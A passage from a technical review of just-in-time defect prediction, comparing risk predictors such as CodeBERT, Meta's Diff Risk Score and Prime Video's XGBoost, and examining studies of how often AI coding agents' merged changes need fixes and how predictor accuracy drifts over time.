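Two of the researchers checked 100 of the changes labelled defective and judged 92 labels correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. This compares well with SZZ. Nam and colleagues cite one study in which only about half of the changes that SZZ flagged had introduced defects, and another in which 14.3% of labels were still wrong after extra filtering. However, their own check relied mainly on developers' messages and did not cover the changes labelled clean.

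The dataset is also narrow. Reverts made up only about 13% of the fix-related commits in these projects, even before the restriction to single functions. The share of defective changes, 24%, results from how the researchers assembled the data. Defective changes are rarer in ordinary use, so precision would be lower.

Four language models were trained on the earlier changes in each project and tested on the latest 10%. CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, did best, with an F1 of 0.397 when given only the added and deleted lines. The models usually did worse when given whole functions, partly because about half or more of the functions exceeded the models' usual input limit. Qwen2.5, by far the largest of the four with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of only 0.354.

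For comparison, flagging every change in this test set would give an F1 of about 0.38. Based on its precision and recall, CodeBERT flagged 56% of the defective changes and 39% of the clean ones, so it separated the two groups only weakly.

Nam and colleagues then altered the inputs to find out what the models were using. In one of their examples, a fix makes a program check that a pointer is valid before using it. Swapping the added and deleted lines turns the fix into a change that removes the check and brings back the crash it prevented. A model that uses the meaning of a change should do much worse on changes reversed this way.

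The two models tested, CodeBERT and Qwen2.5, did only slightly worse when the labels for added and deleted lines were reversed. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.395 to 0.392 and Qwen2.5's from 0.354 to 0.341, which was the largest drop in any of the tests. Exchanging the "before" and "after" versions of the function for about half of the test changes made no real difference to either model.

F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because both models' scores began close to what flagging every change would achieve, so they had little room to fall. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, is more informative. Random guessing would score about 0.24. CodeBERT scored 0.335, and almost exactly the same when the labels for added and removed lines were reversed, so it had learned something about risk that did not depend on which lines were added and which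 were removed.

The evidence for Qwen2.5 is less clear. Its precision fell from 25.8% to 24.3%, compared with 23.6% for flagging changes at random. It may have made slight use of the direction of the change and lost most of that advantage. Both models are small by current standards, and Nam and colleagues left larger ones for future work.

A predictor like CodeBERT could still help decide how much oversight a change gets, since edits to fragile functions may be riskier whether they add or remove something. But it might give nearly the same score to a change that adds a spending limit to a payment system and to one that removes the limit.

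### How Meta built and tested its Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a "SEV", Meta's term for a recorded incident. Abreu and colleagues avoided most of the problems described above when they tested it. They split the changes by date and kept the natural rate of harmful changes in the test set, where 305 of 181,052 changes (0.17%) had caused an incident. The labels came from Meta's incident reviews, in which experts identify the cause of each failure.

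The first version was a logistic regression. The team calculated almost 100 possible inputs, grouped those that were closely correlated and kept about a dozen, favouring ones that developers could understand and act on. The inputs included the usual measures of size, spread and experience, as well as whether the same file or folder had been involved in an earlier incident.

The team then built a language model for the same job:

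1. They started with CodeLlama, a public model for code, in a version with 13 billion parameters.
2. They trained it further on Meta's own code and past changes, so that it learned how a change's title, summary and test plan relate to the edited code. They call the result iDiffLlama.
3. They fine-tuned it on past changes, each followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't.
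4. To score a new change, they supply its title, test plan and code, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "1" as the next token.

The team considered asking a language model for a risk score, but expected its scores to be inconsistent from one change to the next. The token probability can be used to rank changes by risk, but it is not the actual probability of an incident. For training, the team deleted or repeated examples until one change in six was harmful, about a hundred times the real rate.

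The table converts the published percentages into numbers of changes and incidents.

| Share flagged | Changes flagged | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by iDiffLlama | Missed by iDiffLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 57 (18.7%) | 80 (26.2%) | 225 (73.8%) |
| 10% | 18,105 | 85 (27.9%) | 129 (42.3%) | 176 (57.7%) |
| 50% | 90,526 | 258 (84.6%) | 270 (88.5%) | 35 (11.5%) |

The language model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression at the three levels. The improvement is substantial when reviewers can look at only a few changes, but at the 50% level it is 12 incidents, which could be due to chance.

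Most flags are false alarms even with the better model. At the 10% level, reviewers would look at about 140 changes for each one that caused an incident.

The gains depended on both stages of extra training. Without fine-tuning, iDiffLlama caught fewer incidents than the regression at every level. Another model, with 34 billion parameters, was fine-tuned and had trained on Meta's code but not on its past changes. It caught 35.7% of incidents at the 10% level, while the smaller iDiffLlama caught 42.3%. Few organisations could repeat this training, since it used data on 855,282 changes and 1,981 incidents.

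The model also worked in a part of Meta whose changes it had not trained on. When flagging 10% of changes there, it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents, while that organisation's own logistic regression caught 26.3%. Meta has since switched to a fine-tuned Llama model that calculates the score from metadata as well as code, and now uses the score for much more than code freezes.

The safety of automatic landing depends on how often unflagged changes cause incidents. About one in 590 of all changes caused an incident. Among the 90% that iDiffLlama ranked safest, the rate was one in 930, only about a third lower. Among the safest half, it was one in 2,600. The ranking is therefore much better suited to selecting a safe half of all changes than to clearing everything outside the riskiest tenth. Even one in 2,600 may be too high for the most sensitive code, because it exceeds the break-even risk of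 one in 5,000 calculated earlier for a $1m loss.

### Prime Video's much higher scores

Kurup and colleagues report far better results at Amazon's Prime Video, with a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788. They gave XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, 28 inputs taken entirely from the change and the files it edits. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measured properties such as code length and how deeply conditions are nested, and classified the purpose of each change. Standard style checkers counted violations.

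In the test data, 5% of changes were risky (149 risky and 2,831 safe), the same rate as in production. The reported precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 127 changes, only about 9 of which were safe, and missed about 32 risky ones.

Kurup and colleagues describe these two figures in their discussion as results on "held-out 2024 production data", but in their results section they report the same figures as averages from ten-fold cross-validation. They also say they have not yet run a test split by date. The figures therefore do not show how well a model trained on earlier changes predicts the risk of later ones.

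A random split could matter a great deal here because the risky changes seem to come from about 100 code reviews in 40 software packages, so closely related changes could easily appear in both training and test data. The most useful inputs described the structure and complexity of the code. On their own they gave an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the size of the edit alone. Two changes to the same file will have similar values for many of these inputs, so the model may partly be identifying files that had risky changes in the training data. Kurup and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the safe changes. If those came from other packages, telling the packages apart would be enough to raise the score.

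The table compares the main results on a common scale. I have calculated some of the shares from the published precision and recall.

| Predictor | Split | Base rate | Changes flagged | Harmful changes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, open-source projects (Kamei and colleagues) | Random | 20% | 36% | 67% | 37% |
| CodeBERT (Nam and colleagues) | By date | 24% | 43% | 56% | 31% |
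| iDiffLlama (Abreu and colleagues) | By date | 0.17% | 10% | 42% | 0.7% |
| XGBoost (Kurup and colleagues) | Random | 5% | 4% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples (Kurup and colleagues) | No training | 5% | 29% | 79% | 14% |

The datasets and labels differ too much to rank the results strictly, but XGBoost's stands out. Kurup and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change, along with its measured inputs and some business context, and asked whether the change was risky. The model's result, in the last row, may be a better guide to what a team could expect, because it had no labelled examples from Prime Video and so could not benefit from related changes in a training set. Sonnet 4.5 caught as many risky changes as XGBoost but flagged about seven times as many changes overall. It did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had 9% precision and 64% recall, so newer models may do better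 still.

As a next step, Kurup and colleagues planned to run their predictor in shadow mode during live events, scoring real changes as they arrive without affecting which ones land. Engineers could then compare the scores with later incidents, which would be a much stronger test than cross-validation.

### People wrote and reviewed almost all of these changes

Most of the changes in these studies were made before agents wrote much production code. Zeng and colleagues' data end in 2020, and Meta's test period ended in October 2023. None of the studies reports separate results for agent-written changes.

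Kurup and colleagues argue that their inputs still apply to AI-generated code, because complexity and style violations describe a change regardless of who wrote it. Both can be measured in an agent's code, but the same values may not indicate the same risk, and Kurup and colleagues did not test whether they do. For example, an agent that runs the style checker before submitting will produce few violations even when its logic is wrong.

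Other inputs could also become less useful for predicting risk. Zeng and colleagues found that the term "task-number" in a commit message could strongly raise DeepJIT's risk scores on Qt, where the term marks changes that may be bug fixes or new features. If an agent put a task number on every change, the scores would rise for reasons unrelated to risk. Accuracy can also decline over time for human-written code, so a switch to agents would add to an existing problem.

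Using a score also affects the records used in later tests. When Meta blocks a risky change during a code freeze, the author may repair it before it lands. The repaired change then enters the records as harmless, and the original warning looks like a false alarm.

For automatic landing, the most serious gap in the evidence is that the changes in Meta's data had already been through peer review and testing. The safest half's rate of one incident in 2,600 changes was measured with those checks in place. If reviewers had been stopping half of the harmful changes in that group, landing the same changes without review would have caused about 70 incidents instead of 35. Some changes may have low scores because reviewers are good at catching that kind of fault. Incident records don't include the faults reviewers stopped. To estimate how many there were, a team would have to look at what reviewers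 find in low-scoring changes, for example by having people fully review a random sample.

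## Studies of agent-written changes: how often they fail and whether failure can be foreseen

Since early 2025, AI coding agents have submitted enough changes to open-source projects for researchers to study what happens after merging. Most of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of changes from GitHub. It contains 932,791 changes from five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) and 6,618 from people, according to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Studies of this and other data reach different conclusions about whether agent changes do more harm than human ones. None of them measures incidents, so "harm" here means a later fix, a bug traced back to the change, or a revert.

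### Fixes within a month

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for merged changes that soon needed a fix. The researchers used projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They counted a later change as a candidate fix if it merged within 30 days, was labelled as a fix in AIDev, and edited at least one of the same files. Because unrelated changes can edit the same file, they used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether each candidate repaired something the first change had introduced. One of the researchers rechecked 60 pairs that the model had accepted and found 54 to be correct.

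Of 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. In the shorter period for which both agent and human changes were available, 3.68% of agent changes (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human changes (95 of 4,063) had a verified fix. Within the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

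Even if this gap is real, it gives little support to a blanket rule for agent code. A team that reviewed only the agent changes in this comparison would have reviewed 33% of all changes and covered 44% of those that needed a fix. Ranking changes by risk using authorship alone gives an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. By contrast, Meta's average change was more than four times as likely to cause an incident as a change in the half that its model ranked safest.

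The 30-day limit also restricts the result to faults that someone notices quickly, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that faults typically take eight months or more to fix. Developers may fix agent changes faster because they can ask the agent to try again. The agent that made the change wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent changes, while people wrote 89.1% of the fixes to human changes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only in AIDev, which may also have made human changes look better. AIDev has about eight human changes per project over six months. Popular projects merge far more than that, so the search probably missed many fixes written by people. This would lower the measured fix rate more for human changes than for agent changes, because people wrote only 27% of the fixes found for agent changes. If the search missed half of all human-written fixes, correcting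 for this would reduce the ratio of agent to human fix rates from 1.62 to roughly 1.1.

### Bugs traced back to agents

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used SZZ to compare how often agent and human changes introduced bugs. They divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters and drew equal numbers of agent and human changes from each, for a total of 2,275 merged changes of each kind. All the changes came from Python projects with more than 100 stars.

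SZZ identified a smaller share of agent changes than human changes as bug-introducing in every quarter. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (p = 0.021), and the effect was negligible. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a standard correction for four comparisons would require p < 0.0125.

Errors in SZZ could hide a real difference. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which their version of SZZ found 67% of bug-inducing changes, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced bugs. If the false flags fell equally on both groups, and agent changes caused bugs 1.6 times as often, SZZ would show a ratio of only about 1.2. Such errors would not make the group with the higher rate appear to have the lower one.

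A more likely reason for the lower agent rate is that agents did easier work. They most often handled documentation, dependency management and testing, and documentation changes are unlikely to introduce bugs. The researchers did not match agent and human changes by task.

The share of agent changes blamed for bugs also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned what to check, or that the agents had improved. But people also had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

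In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They compared commits by three agents with human commits in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

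The bug-fix ratio comes from a simplified form of SZZ. For each bug fix written by a person, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the agent's share of those previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent's commits precede bug fixes in proportion to its share of all commits, and all three ratios are well below 1.

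Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence on code quality, because their archive lacks 15% to 46% of recent commits and the true previous commit is often missing. The ratio also counts only fixes written by people. If agents write most of the fixes to agent code, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the ratio would exclude most of the bugs that agents cause.

The revert rates avoid that problem, but they vary by agent. Engineers reverted Claude Code's and Aider's commits less often than human ones, but reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often than human ones. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in new projects, where they try things out and undo them.

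### How the choice of measure decides the answer

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues measured how long agent code lasts before someone edits it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged changes in 215 projects until someone edited each line or 2025 ended. They compared agent and human lines using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agent lines are edited divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer.

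Within the same projects, the ratio was 0.83. It was 0.76 for the four agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 0.95 for Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer. The difference between Devin's code and human code was not significant.

These figures give every change equal weight, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical project that merges 100 human changes. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody edits again. The share of new code that people soon edited is 91% if every line has equal weight, but 1% if every change does. When the researchers gave every line equal weight in the real data, the difference between agent and human code was no longer significant.

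In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much the result depends on such choices. They analyzed the same projects under 88 combinations of nine choices. One choice is whether to count third-party code that developers copy into a project. About 34% of the human lines were in folders for copied or machine-generated code, compared with less than 4% of the agent lines. Projects replace such code in bulk, so including it raised the share of human lines later modified from 30% to 50%.

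For Devin, the result depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. A project that reformats its code may edit thousands of lines in one commit, and treating each line as a separate observation counts that one decision thousands of times. When the researchers compared code across projects using this method, they found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only 3 of 22, no more than when they shuffled the labels. When they compared code within projects, they found no difference in any analysis.

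Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code, except when the researchers counted blocks of lines and tracked them by line number. Their other measurement choices changed only the size of the difference.

The reason a study assigns to an edit depends on its method. *Will It Survive?* sorted edits by keywords in their descriptions, including "auth" as a sign of security work. In a version that matched parts of words, "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. As a result, that version classified 29.7% of the commits that modified agent code as preventive work, such as testing and security, compared with 18.8% for human code. Matching whole words reduced these shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

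The same problem affects evidence about bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller, which found that agent code was edited about as often as human code but was edited to fix bugs 1.49 times as often. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that study's design on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the reason for each edit.

Studies also appear to disagree about who maintains agent-written code because they measure different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents wrote most of the verified fixes, while *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* counts every edit and finds that people made most of them. Both findings can be true because most edits are not fixes.

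How long code lasts is a poor measure of harm. Developers edit good code to add features, and may leave faulty code alone because nobody runs it. The evidence therefore does not show that agent changes as a group are much riskier or much safer than human ones. A company could learn more from its own records by comparing incidents and reverts from agent and human changes that do similar work in the same parts of its codebase.

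### Signals at the time of merging

Routing depends on whether a team can tell harmful agent changes from the rest. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested four signals that are known by the time a change merges. One was the number of commits, or saved steps in the work, in a pull request.

The table shows how well each signal separates agent changes that later had a verified fix from those that did not. The AUCs are converted from the published effect sizes, and the brackets show the direction of the signal that gives each AUC. The last column compares changes in the same project that touch the same number of files.

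| Signal | AUC across all projects | Odds of a fix when the signal is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commits | 0.51 (more commits) | 6.1 times |
| Reviews and comments | 0.62 (fewer) | 2.4 times |
| Code edited after first submission | 0.52 (more) | 1.3 times |
| Time under review | 0.61 (shorter) | No significant effect |

The number of commits in a change was the strongest predictor of failure within a project, but it had almost no predictive value across all projects. Differences between agents may explain this. Codex changes typically had one commit and the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents, 5.5%, while Copilot changes typically had four commits and a rate of 3.5%. Pooling the projects mixes such differences with the effect of extra commits, and the two can cancel out. A routing system would therefore need to compare a change with others in the same project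 instead of using one cut-off everywhere.

Few changes have ten times as many commits as others, so the odds ratio of 6.1 is larger than the usual effect. Under the same model, going from one commit to three multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If 4% of one-commit changes in a project needed a fix, about 7% of similar three-commit changes would. That could help to rank changes, but about 93% of the three-commit changes would need no fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues fitted the model to all their data and did not test it on later changes.

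These signals are also not fully available when a team decides whether to review a change. The number of commits includes those that the agent or a developer adds during review, and review comments and review time do not exist until someone has reviewed the change. They could help with a later decision, such as whether a change that needed many rounds of repair should go to a second reviewer before landing.

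Static analysis tools, which check code without running it, can give an earlier signal. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran one such tool, SonarQube, on 206 Python projects before and after 1,210 agent-written bug fixes. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new warning. Most warnings concerned code that would be hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 were for likely bugs, including 23 for calling a function with the wrong number of arguments.

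Cynthia and colleagues found that differences between the agents largely disappeared when they counted warnings per changed line. The total number of warnings may therefore add little information beyond the size of the change. They had no human comparison group and did not check whether the changes with warnings later needed fixes. A call with the wrong number of arguments is still worth blocking because it can crash the program.

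### Prediction from the code itself

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found little useful signal in the facts recorded about each merge, so they suggest that it may be in the code instead. They cite an earlier version of *Will It Survive?*, in which a model that predicted later edits from the code had an AUC of 0.671. The current version reports a slightly higher AUC but weakens their argument, because it adds a simple baseline that outperforms the model.

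Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict, when an agent's change merged, whether anyone would edit each affected file again before the end of 2025. The models used the words and short phrases in 6,661 files and were tested on projects they had not seen. The best models had an AUC of 0.70. A logistic regression that used only the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months had an AUC of 0.78.

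Ranking lines by the model's scores was no better than ranking them by length for finding the lines that people would edit (AUC 0.546 and 0.552, respectively). Predicting when an edit would come was also difficult. With four periods to choose from, ranging from within a day to more than a month, the best models had an average F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

These results measure activity more than risk. People edited about 80% of the files again, often to add features, and a large file already being worked on is likely to be edited again. The word-based models also did not use most of the code's structure and could not reason about what the code does. A current language model that reads the whole change might find faults that they could not.

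None of these studies trains a model to predict which agent changes will cause defects or incidents and then tests it on later agent changes. A team would want that test before letting agent changes land automatically. The high scores that researchers report for agent changes are for predicting other outcomes.

### Why predicting review effort is easier

Change size accounts for most of the 0.96 AUC that Dao and colleagues reported for predicting review effort. Ranking the same later changes by number of changed lines alone gave an AUC of 0.93, which is unsurprising because longer changes give reviewers more to comment on.

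On unfamiliar projects, the model's AUC was 0.83, while size alone gave only 0.65. The other inputs, such as file types and description length, therefore add more on new projects than on familiar ones. Merging habits also differ greatly between users of different agents. Within a minute of submission, 42.9% of Codex changes had merged, compared with 0.1% of Copilot changes. The agent's name is one of the inputs, so the model can partly learn which agents' users merge changes without discussing them.

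Predicting acceptance looks easier still, partly because F1 scores are high for any common outcome. Pansuriya and colleagues had F1 scores above 0.95 using only information available at submission, and the most influential inputs included how clearly the text described the change. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, 77% of closed agent changes had merged, so predicting "accepted" every time would give an F1 of 0.87. Pansuriya and colleagues also did not split the changes by date or project, which may have inflated their scores.

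Review effort is much easier for a model to learn to predict than defects. Every change has a comment count as soon as its review ends. A fifth of changes were labelled high-effort, which gave the model thousands of positive examples. Defects are rarer, appear months later and are often mislabelled.

Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others. Ranking changes by their actual number of comments to predict which would need a fix would give an AUC of 0.38, worse than guessing. Even a perfect prediction of review effort would therefore direct reviewers to the wrong changes. Within a single project the relationship reversed, so an effort score might help there, but a team would have to check this on its own data.

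One reason is that a change with little review activity may not have been reviewed at all. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent changes had no recorded human review. A change that merges within a minute counts as low-effort whether or not it is safe.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether a change is faulty. After adjusting for differences between projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that Codex changes had a 73.5% chance of being merged, compared with 43.0% for Devin changes. Yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 5.5% of merged Codex changes and 3.7% of merged Devin changes. The two studies used different samples, and stricter selection may have kept more of Devin's faulty changes from being merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent changes were clear agent failures.

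### Who really wrote the change

All these comparisons depend on knowing which changes agents wrote. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged changes that AIDev attributes to agents. They judged that the substantial code was written entirely by agents in 67.1% of the changes, by agents and people together in 21.8%, and entirely by people in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. Leaving out the changes written by people barely altered the main result.

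Unmarked agent changes are harder to deal with because researchers count them as human, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose agents wrote 20% of the "human" changes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison, and these needed fixes as often as other agent changes. The true human rate would then be about 2.0% instead of 2.34%, and the agent rate would be 1.8 times the human rate instead of 1.6 times. The same error could hide a difference in studies that found none.

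Unmarked changes are probably common. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025, but only 3.3% came from the agent's own account. The rest carried a signature in the commit message, which developers can remove. In an earlier snapshot of the data, the researchers found Cursor settings files in 28,909 projects but could not attribute any commits to Cursor.

Which agents researchers find also depends on whether they search pull requests or commits. Codex has 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, but Khosravani and Mockus could identify only 843 of its commits. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. During the period that AIDev covers, searching only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code.

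The same agent may also do different kinds of work in pull requests and direct commits. Among Devin's changes with a recognisable task label, new features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. A harm rate measured on pull requests may therefore not apply to an agent that commits directly. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by having its tools record which agent worked on each change and how much of the code a person then rewrote.

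### Old agents and open-source projects

The evidence comes from open-source projects, mostly popular ones. Companies may give agents different tasks, test their work more thoroughly and have more to lose from a failure. The studies of later fixes, traced bugs and code survival cover only merged changes. Like Meta's incident records, they therefore cannot show how often changes would fail if they were merged automatically.

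The agents studied are also out of date. The changes in AIDev end in July 2025, and developers have since moved to newer versions of these agents. Even Khosravani and Mockus's census ends in April 2026. Newer agents may make fewer simple mistakes, but developers may also give them harder work, so their harm rate could rise or fall.

*Will It Survive?* gives some evidence that results can change quickly. Over the whole study period, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. Among changes merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's code went longer than human code before people edited it (hazard ratio 0.61). That figure rests on only 133 Devin changes, and the researchers could not tell whether the agent, its tasks or the way developers used it had changed.

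## Drift: what happens to accuracy when the author is a model

A predictor stays accurate only while new changes resemble the ones it was trained on. Drift occurs when they stop resembling them. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, distinguish three kinds. As an example, suppose the online shop trained its predictor last year, when people wrote all its code, and agents now write much of it.

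An agent's changes may look different from the ones people wrote. Where a person would fix a bug in the retry code by editing ten lines in one file, an agent might add a new class, 150 lines of tests and a page of documentation, spread over six files. The predictor was trained on few harmless bug fixes this large, so it flags many of them as risky.

The base rate may change. Suppose the shop switches off a slow checkout test that had been stopping half of all faulty edits, whatever their size or author. Harmful changes look the same as before, but about twice as many land. The model still ranks changes correctly because the odds of harm have risen by the same factor for every change, but all its scores are too low. If the base rate goes from 1% to 2%, a score of 5% now means a risk of about 9.6%. A team that wants to review every change with a risk above 1% must lower its cut-off to about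 0.5%.

The link between the inputs and harm may also change. Small edits to the retry code used to be safe because the people who made them knew that the payment provider treats a repeated request as a second charge. An agent without this information can submit an edit that charges customers twice but has the same size, spread and file history as the safe ones. The predictor then gives it the same low score. This is the most dangerous kind of drift for automatic landing because neither the changes nor their scores look unusual.

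### How predictors age

McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, followed 37,524 changes in Qt and OpenStack to see how long a predictor stays accurate. A year after training, ranking (measured by AUC) and calibration (measured by the Brier score) had both become considerably worse. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The influence of inputs such as size and experience also rose and fell over time. McIntosh and Kamei advise retraining on data from the last three months.

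That advice is hard to follow because of label delay. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured the time from a harmful change to its fix in ten open-source projects. It ranged from 1 to 4,210 days, with project medians between 15 and 416.5 days. They suggest waiting 90 days before labelling a change harmless, and correcting the label if someone finds a fault later. But a team that does this has no changes labelled harmless from the last 90 days.

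A 90-day wait also mislabels many changes at first. In Spring Integration, the project with the longest median delay, most of the harmful changes would enter the training data labeled harmless and keep that label for months.

Cabral and Minku traced two sudden drops in accuracy to individual rules inside a predictor. A rule for the Camel project flagged changes that touched at least two directories, if the author had made no more than about 677 changes and no more than ten developers had worked on the files. Of the 119 changes used to train the rule, 40% were harmful, twice the project's average of 20%. In one later quarter, only 33 of the 200 changes it flagged (16.5%) were harmful, so the rule had become worse than picking changes at random.

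The Tomcat project shows how late labels can make this worse. After the predictor formed a rule there, only one new change matched it in more than five years. During that time, labels arrived for 107 old changes that matched the rule, and 105 were harmful. The predictor's confidence in the rule therefore rose, even though such changes had almost disappeared. When they returned, the rule flagged 111 in one quarter, and 95 were harmless.

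The base rate, meaning the share of labelled changes that were harmful, also shifted over time. In Camel, it fell from about 40% to less than 10% over the project's history, with several jumps to more than 50%. In another project, Fabric8, two such jumps coincided with major restructurings of the code. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the long declines may mean the software matured, or only that people found faults faster in the early years.

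### Learning from a stream of changes

Online methods update the predictor whenever a label arrives, instead of training it once. Researchers test them by replaying a project's history in order, so that each prediction uses only labels available at the time.

Cabral and colleagues built ORB (Oversampling Rate Boosting), which combines many small decision trees that grow as examples arrive. ORB tracks the share of recent changes that the trees flag. If that share rises above a set level, such as 40%, ORB gives harmless examples more weight in training, and if it falls below, ORB gives harmful ones more weight.

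Each method's score was the geometric mean of two recalls, the share of harmful changes it flagged and the share of harmless changes it passed. Flipping a coin would score about 50. ORB averaged 63, while a similar method trained only on a recent window of changes, as McIntosh and Kamei recommend, averaged 55, probably because discarding old examples removed too many of the rare harmful ones. An existing online method averaged 61, but its two recalls were much further apart than ORB's.

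Cabral and Minku then tried to detect drift before the labels arrive. Their method, PBSA (Prediction-Based Sampling Adjustment), also monitors the share of changes flagged. If that share rises too far above its target, PBSA retrains the predictor on recent unlabelled changes, treating them as harmless because most are. If the share falls too far below the target, PBSA retrains the predictor on past harmful changes. During Tomcat's bad period, this raised the score from 42 to 53. Accuracy generally became steadier across the ten projects, but in eight of them PBSA found a smaller share of the harmful changes than ORB did.

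PBSA could be risky for agent-written code. Cabral and Minku designed it for drift in which formerly risky kinds of change become safe, and they saw the link to harm shift only in that direction. If a new agent submits more faulty changes, the share flagged may rise for good reason, and PBSA would then train the predictor to flag fewer changes. If the agent's faults are in changes that look safe, as in the double-charging example, the share flagged may not move.

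Another approach is to get labels sooner. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) uses the results of people's inspections of risky changes. *Just-In-Time Quality Assurance with Assistance of Automated Defect Prediction and Code Testing* (Tian, Song and Su, 2026) uses automatically generated tests instead. Its system labels a change as harmful as soon as a test finds a fault, but waits before labeling a change that passes as harmless, because tests miss many faults. A second model, trained by rewards and penalties, selects which changes are worth testing.

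On 43,011 changes from five Java and Python projects, this system's recall was 6.3% to 21.6% higher than that of three earlier methods that the researchers also combined with testing, and it ran 2.9% to 24.8% fewer tests. But early labels of this kind cover only faults that tests can find. An agent that runs the same tests before submitting will already have fixed those faults, so the faults that remain will have no early labels.

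*KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives the predictor more context by maintaining a graph of a project's files, authors, code structure and past changes, and updating it with every change. In the paper's example, a change moves a file to another folder without editing its contents. The change looks harmless, but it breaks the build because a file elsewhere still refers to the old location.

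Across 11 Apache projects, KG-Commit had an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.792 for JITLine and 0.716 for logistic regression. The difference between KG-Commit and JITLine was not statistically significant.

In the same study, measured accuracy depended heavily on the method of testing. One comparison predictor, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.810 when the researchers split changes at random into training and test sets. Its AUC fell to 0.747 when they trained it once on earlier changes and tested it on later ones, and recovered only to 0.768 with regular retraining. Part of that recovery may be noise. LApredict ranks changes only by the number of added lines, so retraining can do little to improve it, yet its AUC also differed by 0.025 between the last two tests.

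Hesamolhokama and colleagues also kept adjusting each project's cut-off to suit its recent labels, and the final values ranged from 0.25 in Hive to 0.75 in Flink. A team that retrains its predictor but keeps the old cut-off may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Inputs that change meaning when an agent is the author

People wrote almost all the changes in these histories. A switch to agents could cause a larger and more sudden shift, because several standard inputs describe the author or depend on how people work.

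Author experience is the clearest case. Few of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified came from the agent's own account, so most of them count toward a person's total number of changes. Suppose a developer with 300 changes used to submit 20 a month and now submits 60 with an agent's help. She will pass the Camel rule's threshold of 677 changes after about six months instead of 19, although she may have read little of the new code. If the agent has its own account, it may soon look like the most experienced developer in the company, even in parts of the code it has never edited.

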